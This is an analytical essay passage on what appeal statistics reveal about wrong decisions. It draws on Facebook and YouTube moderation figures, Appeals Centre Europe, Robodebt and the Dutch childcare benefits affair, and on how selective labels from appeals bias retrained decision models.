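The Facebook figures below cover the EU from January to June 2025. The YouTube figures cover all of 2025 and come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music and video in uploads.

| | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per decision | Reversals per appeal |
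|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts and other content removed | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Facebook accounts closed | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| Facebook Marketplace listings removed | 10,088,825 | 141,491 | 11,558 | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| YouTube Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 | 12,840,608 | about 8,657,000 | 0.5% | 67.4% |

YouTube's overturn rate is almost twice Facebook's rate for posts, but the two rates measure different things. Meta reviews its own decisions, while on YouTube the rightsholder who made the claim reviews the dispute. If the rightsholder doesn't answer within 30 days, the claim lapses, so an uploader can win without anyone having looked at the video. In the tax audits described earlier, by contrast, failing to answer counted against the person being audited.

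The appeal rate also depends on what a platform removes. Spam made up almost 11 million of Facebook's 23.8 million content removals, and people appealed only 3.6 per cent of the spam removals. Excluding spam raises the appeal rate from 9.5 to 14.5 per cent. A platform with less spam would seem to have more dissatisfied users even if it treated all other content as Facebook does.

Even within one row, some appeals concern decisions that aren't counted there, because Meta counts a complaint when it arrives and the removal may date from an earlier period. In one small category, Facebook stopped 1,665 publishers and creators from earning money for posting unoriginal content and received 3,054 complaints about such restrictions, which would give an "appeal rate" of 183 per cent.

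Platforms published their first reports in a common format in February 2026. The European Commission says that formats and categories previously varied widely. The shared template makes the tables easier to compare, but the platforms still differ in their users, rules and spam. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. That average calls for the same caution, because the platforms with the most appeals will dominate it.

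We cannot tell from this how many decisions were wrong. If Meta decided every appeal correctly, the method used earlier for Medicare Advantage gives a range of 3.3 to about 94 per cent for the share of Facebook's content removals that were wrong.

### Who appeals when it costs nothing

Even when filing is free, appeal rates vary by the kind of removal. People contested 21 per cent of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct, and Meta restored the content in 12 per cent of those cases. They contested only 2.6 per cent of removals under its cybersecurity rules, but Meta restored the content in 94 per cent of those cases. In both categories, Meta restored about 2.5 per cent of all removed content after appeals.

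The 94 per cent success rate for cybersecurity appeals is consistent with two explanations. Appeals may have caught most of the mistakes. If automated accounts posted most of the malicious links, nobody would be there to appeal those removals, and the few real people caught by mistake would nearly always win. But many real people may also have lost a harmless link and not cared enough to appeal.

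People seem to appeal more when they have more to lose. Facebook closed 106 million accounts, most of them probably fake, under its "account integrity" rules and received complaints about 2.7 per cent of those closures. Complaints came to about 40 per cent of closures made for other reasons, far above the rate for removed posts. Losing an account can mean losing years of photographs and contacts, while a user may forget a removed comment by the next day. Shavell's argument allows for this difference, since users have no reason to spend even a minute on an appeal that is worth nothing to them.

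Facebook's figures don't show that people who earn money from their posts appeal more than ordinary users. Its software restricted earnings on 893,650 pieces of content, and creators contested only 5.9 per cent of these restrictions. They won 36 per cent of those complaints, about the same share as people whose content Facebook had removed. Most posts may earn too little to be worth a complaint. Meta doesn't separate full-time creators from people who make a few euros a month, so the average could hide a much higher appeal rate among full-time creators.

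Sarah Myers West's survey found that some people don't know how to appeal or expect no reply. Lyons and colleagues report that many of the 230 respondents who did appeal also had trouble. Platforms often gave no instructions, some never replied, and others had no review process. Nearly half of all respondents had appealed, so they were probably more engaged than most users. Other users may be more likely not to know how to appeal or to expect no reply.

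Poor information may explain even more of the drop between the platform's review and the outside body. In six months, Facebook turned down about 4.4 million complaints about removed content and closed accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received 5,194 eligible disputes about Facebook in a whole year, or roughly one for every 850 of those rejections. Other certified bodies also take cases, and many users with weak complaints will have given up. But the Appeals Centre says every platform it covers needs to do more to tell people that such bodies exist. A network of these bodies asked TikTok for clearer signposting in July 2025. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not reply when the network followed up in December.

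### Languages with more and fewer reversals

Meta also publishes the share of automated removals that it later reversed in each EU language. On Facebook, this was 23.1 per cent for Italian and 20.6 per cent for Spanish, compared with 6.0 per cent for Romanian and 5.9 per cent for Slovenian. Meta calls the measure an approximate indicator of accuracy, because some restored posts were not removed in error and some mistaken removals are never reversed.

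Slovenian speakers may appeal less often than Italian speakers, like Group B in the earlier example of a benefits agency. That would lower the Slovenian rate even if Facebook's software was equally inaccurate in both languages, so the figures are not enough to conclude that the software is almost four times as accurate in Slovenian as in Italian.

The measure also leaves out harmful posts that the software never removed, because it counts only reversed removals. Slovak had a reversal rate of 9.8 per cent, slightly below English. But digiQ, a Slovak civic association, brought the Appeals Centre a large set of disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak. According to the Centre, automated filters had missed these posts or the platforms had not assessed them. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases in which it reviewed the content. These cases came from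 several platforms and digiQ chose them, so the 84 per cent isn't an error rate for Slovak.

The Appeals Centre offers its forms in only seven languages, which don't include Lithuanian or Slovak. Lithuania and Slovakia are still among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, so the language limit doesn't appear to have kept whole countries away. But in a small country, one organisation that files in English can raise the per-person figure a great deal, so the ranking doesn't show whether an ordinary Lithuanian user could complete the form.

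The evidence on income and education is worse. Meta, YouTube and the Appeals Centre don't publish the income or education of people who appeal. Their reports count complaints, so even the number of people who appeal is unclear. In Cook County, researchers could match appeals to neighbourhoods and compare rich with poor. Nobody can do that with these reports, so we don't know whether free filing has closed the gap in appeals.

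### Copyright claims and the threat of a lawsuit

Content ID compares each upload with reference files from rightsholders such as record labels. When it finds a match, it claims the video automatically, and the rightsholder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. In 2025, rightsholders chose to take the revenue for over 90 per cent of claims. Disputing a claim is free, but the uploader's legal risk grows if they persist.

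YouTube published counts for each step of disputes over claims made between July and December 2023. Claimants rejected 1,405,147 disputes, and uploaders appealed 84,665 of those, or 6 per cent. Uploaders appealed another 94,343 claims without disputing them first. Once an uploader appeals, the claimant has to release the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video. A removal can bring a copyright strike, a penalty against the uploader's channel. Uploaders won 97,175 of the appeals and lost 81,833.

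In 84 per cent of the lost appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Claimants can allow seven days for this before the removal takes effect, and an uploader who does either in time avoids the strike. YouTube removed the other 13,486 videos. Uploaders filed a counter-notice, which is a legal request to put the video back, for 2,996 of these, or 22 per cent.

A counter-notice is free to send, but the uploader has to provide an address, which the claimant would need for a lawsuit, and US law requires a statement under penalty of perjury. If YouTube accepts the notice, it forwards a copy to the claimant, who has ten business days to show evidence of legal action, which YouTube says should name the uploader. Fewer than 1 per cent of counter-notices led to a lawsuit, but even that risk could outweigh the value of a video. If defending a case would cost $20,000, a 1 per cent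 chance of being sued has an expected cost of $200. An uploader who couldn't recover her legal costs would rationally give up a video that earns $50, even if she was certain to win.

The uploaders who gave up may also have had weaker cases. Some could have decided they were in the wrong when they saw that the claimant was willing to file a legal request, and the threat of a strike probably deters people who know they copied something. YouTube doesn't rule on who owns the rights, so we can't tell from its counts how many uploaders with valid cases gave up because of the threat.

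The threat does not deter everyone. Uploaders sent counter-notices for 7.5 per cent of removals requested through YouTube's public web form in late 2023, and for 9.9 per cent in 2025. These rates are far higher than the dispute rate for Content ID, where the first step carries little legal risk. A removal takes down the whole video, so the uploader has more reason to contest it. The web form is also open to anyone and attracts more false claims. YouTube's staff rejected over 6 per cent of requests made through the form as likely abuse, more than ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. Uploaders sent counter-notices for fewer than 2 per cent of removals requested through those other tools.

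This is some of the best evidence that contests track errors, because staff checked for abuse without relying on uploaders' complaints. The evidence from Content ID is weaker. YouTube reports that uploaders disputed 0.97 per cent of rightsholders' manual claims and 0.42 per cent of automated ones. The automated claims may have been more accurate, though rightsholders may also use manual claims for more debatable cases. YouTube may therefore be able to use dispute rates to decide which tool to examine first, but not to work out how many of the billions of undisputed claims are wrong.

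YouTube refused to forward 76 per cent of the counter-notices it received, so most failed before the claimant saw them. Some had no legal basis. One uploader, for example, thought crediting the copyright owner was the same as having permission. Others lacked a required detail, such as the sender's address. An uploader who has a valid licence but omits a detail can therefore lose just as someone with no case does, much like the taxpayers who sent the IRS too little evidence.

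### What reaches the out-of-court bodies

From April 2025 to March 2026, the Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and had enough information. It issued 10,285 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
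| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre overturned 88 per cent of the decisions if we include defaults and 59 per cent if we exclude them. Only the second figure measures how often the Centre judged the platform to be wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, also appears to include defaults in its finding that over three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform.

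Account suspensions matter most to many users, but they produced the fewest substantive reviews. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the content and reached a judgment in fewer than 150, of which it overturned 35 per cent. Most of the rest ended or will end in a default, which formally counts as a win for the user. Platforms told the Centre in some cases that they couldn't find the content. If they were also less willing to send it when their decision looked weak, the 35 per cent figure would be too low.

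The reviewed cases also come from an unusual group of appellants. Three civil society organisations, including digiQ, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases in which the Centre saw the content. All three work against hate speech and look for posts that break the rules. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent of their cases, which helps explain why it overturned 63 per cent of decisions to leave content up and 52 per cent of decisions to remove it. Like the condominium associations in Cook County, the organisations spare individuals the work of filing, but they also choose which errors to appeal.

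Facebook's internal figures for the same kind of complaint are very different. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported posts and other user content made 1,942,363 complaints about Facebook's decisions, and Meta removed the content in 190,252 cases, or 9.8 per cent. One reason may be that ordinary users report things they merely dislike, while an organisation learns the rules and picks clear cases. Meta may also be too reluctant to admit that it missed something. The two rates don't show which explanation matters more, because nobody has given the same complaints to both reviewers.

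### Weak filings and thinner reviews

Facebook received almost 9 million complaints in six months, or about 50,000 a day. These covered content removals, account closures, Marketplace listings and complaints by people who had reported something. When filing is free, someone with a 2 per cent chance of success has no reason to hold back. Some kinds of complaint almost never succeed. People complained 306,193 times that Facebook had left up advertisements or other business content they had reported, and Meta removed the content in 803 cases. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, the company, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, received 161 appeals from people who had reported content. It approved none, rejected 2 and classed 159 as invalid.

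A low success rate may also reflect poor reviewing. The Appeals Centre has examined 45 cases of suspected fraud and scams that platforms left up, and overturned the platform's decision in 36 of them. If many of the 306,193 complaints that Meta turned down were about scam advertisements, some of them may have been justified.

Too many appeals can also make reviews less accurate. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hours of reviewing time a day and receives 10,000 appeals, half of them justified. Each appeal gets six minutes, and reviewers decide 90 per cent correctly. They restore 4,500 posts that should be up and 500 that shouldn't. The platform then adds a one-tap appeal button. Appeals rise to 60,000, of which 10,000 are justified, and each gets one minute. If accuracy falls to 70 per cent, reviewers restore 7,000 posts correctly and 15,000 by mistake.

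The button has helped 2,500 more wronged users, but two-thirds of the reversals are now errors, which is a serious problem for anyone who retrains a moderation model on them. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram. That includes any time in a queue, so reviewers probably spend much less on a typical case, though an obvious mistake may need only seconds.

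To limit misuse, Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. The number of complaints someone files is a poor guide to whether the complaints are unfounded. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent the Appeals Centre hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts related to one football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. When the Centre published its report, it had reviewed the content in 20 of them and overturned Meta's decision in all 20.

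## What institutions do with the appeals they lose

When a platform doesn't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed post, the user wins by default, but nobody examines the decision, so the platform doesn't find out what was wrong with it. Other institutions may also limit what they learn from a lost appeal, by conceding before a hearing or by applying the ruling only to the person who appealed. Appeals bring an institution only the errors that people choose to contest, and its response determines which of those lead to a wider correction.

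### Losing a case to keep a rule

Marc Galanter's 1974 article "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" explains why an institution might choose to lose a case. Galanter's *Afterword* restates the article's main distinction between one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally, and repeat players, who take part in many similar cases over time. A one-shotter cares about the result of her own case, while a repeat player with enough money and staff can also "play for rules" (Galanter's phrase, quoted in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*), settling cases that might produce a damaging rule and fighting those that might produce a useful one.

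Suppose an agency has demanded $2,000 from each of 10,000 people using a method that may be unlawful, and 100 of them appeal. If the agency cancels those 100 debts, it gives up $200,000 and can still collect $19.8 million. If it instead fights one case to a ruling that covers everyone, and has a 50 per cent chance of losing, its expected loss is $10 million. An appellant whose debt is cancelled gets everything she asked for, so she has no reason to insist on a ruling.

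Leaving aside legal costs, conceding every appeal is cheaper than risking such a ruling whenever the share of people who appeal is smaller than the chance of losing. In this example, half of the 10,000 would have to appeal before conceding cost the agency as much as risking a ruling. Low appeal rates therefore not only hide errors but also make it cheap for an institution to keep a faulty rule and pay off the few people who object.

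The rulings that do appear can then mislead. If the agency concedes 90 of the 100 appeals, fights the 10 in which the appellant kept no records, and wins nine of them, the rulings will make it seem that the method was upheld in nine of ten challenges. Priest and Klein assumed equal stakes for both sides when they predicted win rates, but here the agency has 10,000 debts at stake and the appellant has one.

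In US trial courts, governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals, according to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024). That fits Galanter's argument, but governments may also have had better cases.

Australian figures show the choice of cases more directly. After a tribunal's first review of a welfare decision, either the recipient or the government can ask for a second. Yearly figures in the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* add up to 8,085 decisions on social security payments changed at first review from July 2020 to June 2024. The government asked for a second review only 216 times. It got a change in 105 cases, or 49 per cent of the number it brought, compared with 31 per cent for recipients. These percentages are approximate because some cases began in one year and ended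 in another. The government may have chosen its strongest cases, or its lawyers may have argued them better. It let most of its losses stand, but the figures don't show whether it decided later cases differently.

### Robodebt and income averaging

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began using income averaging to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

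Suppose a student earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits, then leaves benefits and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She correctly declares no income for the first 13, but averaging her income over the year makes it $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appears to have been overpaid $6,500. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which brings her debt to $7,150. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake when it spread people's wages over weeks they had not worked.

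The department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or the department did not accept their explanation, the system raised a debt. Before Robodebt, officials investigated the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the law required it to use people's actual fortnightly income.

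Some people won their appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered. Carney made four more rulings against the method that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

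Kyrou gives the wider count from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 first reviews and accepted it in about 114. The department defended its approach by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. But the inquiry found that the members who accepted it had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful, so their decisions did not answer Carney's argument.

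### Where the correction stopped

These appeals succeeded at every stage except the last, in which a ruling changes later decisions. The department's lawyers reviewed Carney's ruling that the method was unlawful and found no grounds to challenge it. That gave the department good reason to stop using the method, but it continued, and it did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The inquiry also found that nobody had told the departmental secretary about the adverse rulings, although the law required the secretary to take relevant ones into account. The rulings therefore reached the department's lawyers but not the people who could have ended the scheme.

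The tribunal's procedures made this easier. First reviews took place in private, usually without the department present. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, partly to protect people's privacy, so someone with an identical debt, or their lawyer, could not look up Carney's reasoning. A decision for one person also did not bind the member who heard the next case.

An appeal by the department would have led to a second review, whose decisions the tribunal usually published. In May 2018, departmental lawyers recommended against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. Galanter would expect this of a repeat player, but it is only one recommendation, and on other occasions the lawyers found no error to appeal. Some officials also saw a danger in not appealing. The Goulburn Post quotes an email warning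 that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box".

Losing appeals cost the department very little. Robodebt took more than $750 million from about 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), or an average of just under $2,000 each. If each of the 431 adverse rulings cancelled a debt of that size, together they cost the department about $850,000. Even if those debts were ten times as large, the rulings would have cost about 1 per cent of what the scheme took.

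The tribunal did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to infer that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed him to criticise Robodebt in public. His 2018 journal article, along with another tribunal ruling, led the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft, in August 2018, concluded that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

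The government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. That was 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the 431 rulings came after the scheme had ended, too late to serve as a warning, but Carney identified the fault in his first ruling, when most of the harm could still have been avoided.

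### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents appealed to a court that made the same error as the tax authority. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and later had to prove what they had paid for care. If they could prove only some of it, the authority demanded the whole advance back. It based this "all-or-nothing" approach on the Childcare Act, according to *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* (Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten, 2021).

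Suppose a family received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000 and had to pay the other €1,000 itself, but can prove only €700 of that payment. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the family must repay the full €9,000 because it can't prove the remaining €300. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the unproven costs, the family would repay €270.

The judicial division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for these cases, accepted the strict reading from 2011 until October 2019. The court reviewed its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021) and concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier. It apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

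An overturn rate would have given false reassurance throughout those years. If 100 families like the one above had appealed before October 2019 on that ground alone, the court would have upheld all 100 decisions. After that date, it would have overturned them on the same files. The bounds calculated earlier for Medicare Advantage rest on the assumption that every upheld decision is correct, so bounds calculated that way would have excluded the errors the court shared with the tax authority. Experts reviewing a random sample would also have missed those errors if they had followed the court's reading of the law.

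In its own review, the highest court says that it could have read the law differently. This makes it hard to defend the decisions on the ground that the court's reading was the law at the time. But the court still considers full repayment appropriate for parents who could not account for any of the money, so it is unclear how many decisions a fairer reading would have reversed.

The court says it used a uniform rule to treat parents equally and make the law predictable. It made the rule too rigid, and it now recommends deciding case by case until judges have seen the range of situations a rule will cover. It also says judges should check an agency's information more critically and leave more room for internal dissent. From 2015 the court had become stricter with the government in other areas, such as gas extraction and housing fines, but not in these cases. The court's president chaired the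 group that led the review, though an independent committee monitored the review.

Two parents' appeals finally changed the rule on 23 October 2019, and the new reading affected hundreds of pending cases, according to Nextens. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues credit the court's 2019 rulings with making proportionality a central issue in Dutch administrative law again (*De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*). A public ruling from a court that agencies had to follow could therefore change the rule for other cases, which Carney's private ruling could not. The court's review did not reopen the cases of parents whose appeals had already ended, although the court considered requests to revise individual rulings.

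### The case for conceding

Conceding a case can be the fairest thing to do. When a refusal is plainly wrong, the person refused shouldn't have to wait months for a hearing just because a ruling might help other people.

A ruling may also depend on one person's circumstances. If a tribunal cancels a debt because the claimant found a missing payslip, the agency learns little about anyone else's debt. Changing a general rule after every such loss could make later decisions worse. This happened in the earlier example, where the agency began approving every claim with an accountant's papers.

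Officials also cite the volume of decisions as a defence. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against Robodebt. She said nobody could read all of the roughly 13,000 decisions made each year, The New Daily reports. That is reasonable, but the 431 rulings against averaging came to only about 62 a year, and the department's lawyers had already read Carney's. They could have passed the important rulings on to her.

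These defences work poorly for Robodebt, because Carney had ruled on the method and not on one person's payslips. Holmes also found problems beyond an overloaded department, and her preface describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light (reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

### Making a lost appeal count for others

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish any decision its president thinks involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy. The president must also tell ministers about systemic problems, and can send an important case to a panel of senior members. Most other members must then take the panel's ruling into account in similar cases. Kyrou would like to think that, under these rules, the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt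 by March 2017.

Kyrou acknowledges that the department could still avoid a panel ruling by offering the appellant a favourable settlement. The president could alert ministers without a ruling, but only after someone had noticed the problem. None of the reforms he describes requires an agency to record why it settled.

Recorded reasons would also help people interpret the totals. The share of welfare decisions changed at first review rose from 26 per cent in 2022–23 to 49 per cent in 2023–24. Part of this rise reflected old errors rather than a recent decline in officials' accuracy. The Administrative Review Council cites a note by Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, that some of these cases concerned income apportionment, an unlawful practice it had used until December 2020. The agency does not publish the number of applications for its own internal reviews or their outcomes.

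When an agency concedes an appeal, it could record whether the reason was new evidence, a misread document, an official's mistake in applying a rule, or doubt about the rule itself. Suppose it concedes 100 appeals, 15 of them because it doubts the rule. Those 15 matter most to people who never appealed, since the agency may have used the same rule in thousands of other decisions.

A duty to recheck similar cases would directly help people who did not appeal. Software often makes this easier, because an agency can search for every decision that used a particular method. When the Australian government finally cancelled the debts based on averaging, it did so for everyone affected, including people who had not appealed.

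If this duty applied only after a ruling, an agency would have even more reason to avoid one by conceding. The duty would have to cover concessions too, at least those made because of doubt about a rule. An agency might then record "new evidence" as the reason to escape the work, so someone outside the agency should check a sample of the files. The US Taxpayer Advocate's study of conceded Tax Court cases shows that this is feasible. The Advocate read 256 files and found 50 in which an examiner had rejected documents that an appeals officer or IRS lawyer later accepted.

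## What models learn from contested decisions

Developers train a decision model on past cases, each labeled with the answer the model should give. When an agency overturns a refusal on appeal, it can add the case to its training data, labeled as one it should have approved. The agency has no second decision on a refusal that nobody contested. The easiest option is to use the original decision as the label, which treats every unappealed error as a correct answer.

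### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision selected. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to her.

Suppose a bank refuses most applicants with irregular incomes, but a loan officer approves the few who explain their finances well in person, and 95 per cent of them repay. The bank records their incomes and repayments but not the conversations. A model trained on these records would rate everyone with an irregular income as very likely to repay. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading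 tests of the model. The tests are affected because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve, as D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

Medicine has long had a version of the problem, called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients with typical symptoms, the hospital's records will contain few confirmed cases among patients with unusual symptoms.

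An appeal produces a corrected label only if the person files and a reviewer then rules on the case. When a platform loses by default, no one has judged the post, and a reviewer who wrongly upholds a refusal adds a false label to the data.

*E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) describes a model that predicted how a marketplace's staff would settle disputes between buyers and sellers. Its predictions were counted as correct in 96 per cent of cases without an appeal, 88 per cent of those with one and 80 per cent of those with two. The paper suggests that appealed cases are harder, and staff sometimes received new information on appeal. But the check was also weaker for cases without an appeal, because the first decision was treated as the right answer. A prediction that repeated a staff member's mistake would therefore have counted as correct.

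### Missing at random and missing not at random

Labels are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded details, whether someone has a label is unrelated to what the label would be. Under this assumption, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, can calculate a single estimate of how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. Without any assumption about who has a label, they can calculate only a range.

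Labels are missing not at random when their absence depends on unobserved facts, such as the missing value itself. Adjusting for recorded variables then cannot fully correct for the missing labels. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) call this problem notoriously difficult in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* and say that solving it typically requires additional information.

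Appeals usually fit the second description. Suppose two women of the same age, with the same recorded earnings, lose the same benefit on the same day. One has payslips that contradict the agency's figures and a sister who once won an appeal. The other has no payslips and doubts that anyone would read her letter. The agency's files contain none of this, so a model would treat the two women identically, even though the first is more likely to appeal and more likely to have been wronged.

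In the review of Michigan's automated fraud findings, people with a wrong finding were several times as likely to have appealed as those whose finding stood. Some of that difference might disappear in a comparison of claimants with identical records, but people's knowledge of their own earnings probably explains part of it. People with wrong decisions can also be less likely to appeal, as when a disability claimant is too ill to do so. An agency therefore can't assume that unappealed refusals are always sounder than appealed ones, or the reverse.

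### Two rounds of retraining

In the earlier example of a benefits agency, appeals corrected 32 of 100 errors in Group A and 12 of 200 in Group B. If the agency counts every other decision as correct, its training data will show error rates of 3.2 per cent for Group A and 1.2 per cent for Group B, when the true rates are 10 and 20 per cent.

Suppose 1,000 similar people from each group apply every year and appeal at the same rates as before. Suppose also that each retraining prevents as many errors as appeals had corrected the year before.

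| | Group A: actual errors | Group A: corrected on appeal | Group B: actual errors | Group B: corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 32 | 200 | 12 |
| After one retraining | 68 | 22 | 188 | 11 |
| After two retrainings | 46 | 15 | 177 | 11 |

Errors fall by 54 per cent in Group A and by 12 per cent in Group B. Group B starts with twice as many errors as Group A and ends with almost four times as many. But the agency can see only the corrected errors, and the gap between the groups in those shrinks from 20 to 4. An official who followed the appeals would think the model now treats the groups almost equally.

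Retraining still helps in this example. Total errors fall from 300 to 223, and neither group is worse off. But Group B could lose out if the agency had money for only a fixed number of awards and gave more of them to Group A.

A real model's decisions might change more abruptly. Suppose it can identify applicants who resemble the people the agency wrongly refused. In the training data, 32 per cent of those people in Group A have the label "approve", as do 6 per cent in Group B. If the agency sets the model to approve anyone whose estimated chance of having that label is above 25 per cent, it will approve all such applicants in Group A and none in Group B. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it will keep refusing them in both groups. Retraining would then never fix the fault, and the agency would lose the same 44 appeals every year.

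### Giving each correction more weight

The agency can begin by treating unappealed decisions as unknown instead of correct. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for data of this kind, in which some cases are confirmed and the rest could go either way. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for when some true cases are more likely than others to be confirmed. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor, and so gets a diagnosis, depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. For appeals, the important quantity is

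e(x) = probability that an appeal corrects the decision, given that it is wrong and the person has recorded details x

In the example, e(x) is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 in Group A and 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 in Group B. Dividing the corrections by these chances gives the true totals of errors, 32 / 0.32 = 100 in Group A and 12 / 0.06 = 200 in Group B. Each correction in Group A represents about 3 errors, and each in Group B about 17. Training a model with these weights would put more emphasis on Group B's errors.

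The agency cannot learn from its appeals alone how likely errors are to be corrected, because twelve corrections could come from 200 errors with a 6 per cent chance of correction each, or from 24 errors with a 50 per cent chance.

The agency can calculate the appeal rate among all refused people from its files, but using that rate instead gives a misleading comparison of the two groups. The rate was 15 per cent in Group A and 6 per cent in Group B. Dividing by these rates gives 213 wrong refusals in Group A and 200 in Group B, so the agency would conclude that it treated Group A slightly worse. The estimate for Group A is more than twice the true number because wrongly refused people there were six times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones. Wrongly refused people were also more likely to appeal in Group B, but the estimate there happens to be correct because reviewers rejected enough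 of their good appeals to cancel this out.

Chen and colleagues tested weighting on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten bank officers whose decisions depended partly on a factor hidden from the models, and deleted the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Weighting the remaining loans by their recorded features produced predictions about as accurate as those made without any correction. The selection was artificial, but the result is what we would expect when labels are missing not at random.

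Large weights also magnify random variation. If Group B happened to win 15 appeals one year instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 200 errors to 250, even if the agency had made no more mistakes than before.

Weighting fails completely for cases that have no chance of a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of defendants who are legally ineligible for bail, whom judges never release. Appeals have similar gaps. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, the company offers no appeal when it removes child exploitation imagery. If its software mistook a family's holiday photograph for such imagery, no appeal could correct the error, and weighting other people's appeals could not reliably make up for the missing one.

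### Ranges and differences between decision-makers

An agency that doesn't know the chances can still calculate a range for the share of refusals that were wrong. If reviewers ruled correctly on every appeal, the method used earlier for Medicare Advantage gives a range of 8 to 93 per cent for Group A and 3 to 97 per cent for Group B. These ranges overlap too much to show which group the agency treats worse.

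A range can sometimes still support a decision. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions, and fairness by how similar two groups' approval rates are. Their test checks whether the current algorithm could be among the best available, whatever the missing labels are. If not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing labels. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still under way.

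Researchers can narrow the uncertainty further if several decision-makers differ in how strict they are. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method for this called contraction. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar defendants to two judges, and one judge releases 90 out of 100 while the other releases 80. The researcher starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is known, and removes the 10 the model rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 are those the model would have released, so the researcher can compare how many of them missed their trial with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

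*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct predictions based only on data from released defendants. It reports that the corrected algorithms were more accurate and removed the discrimination it measured between white and Black defendants with the same underlying risk.

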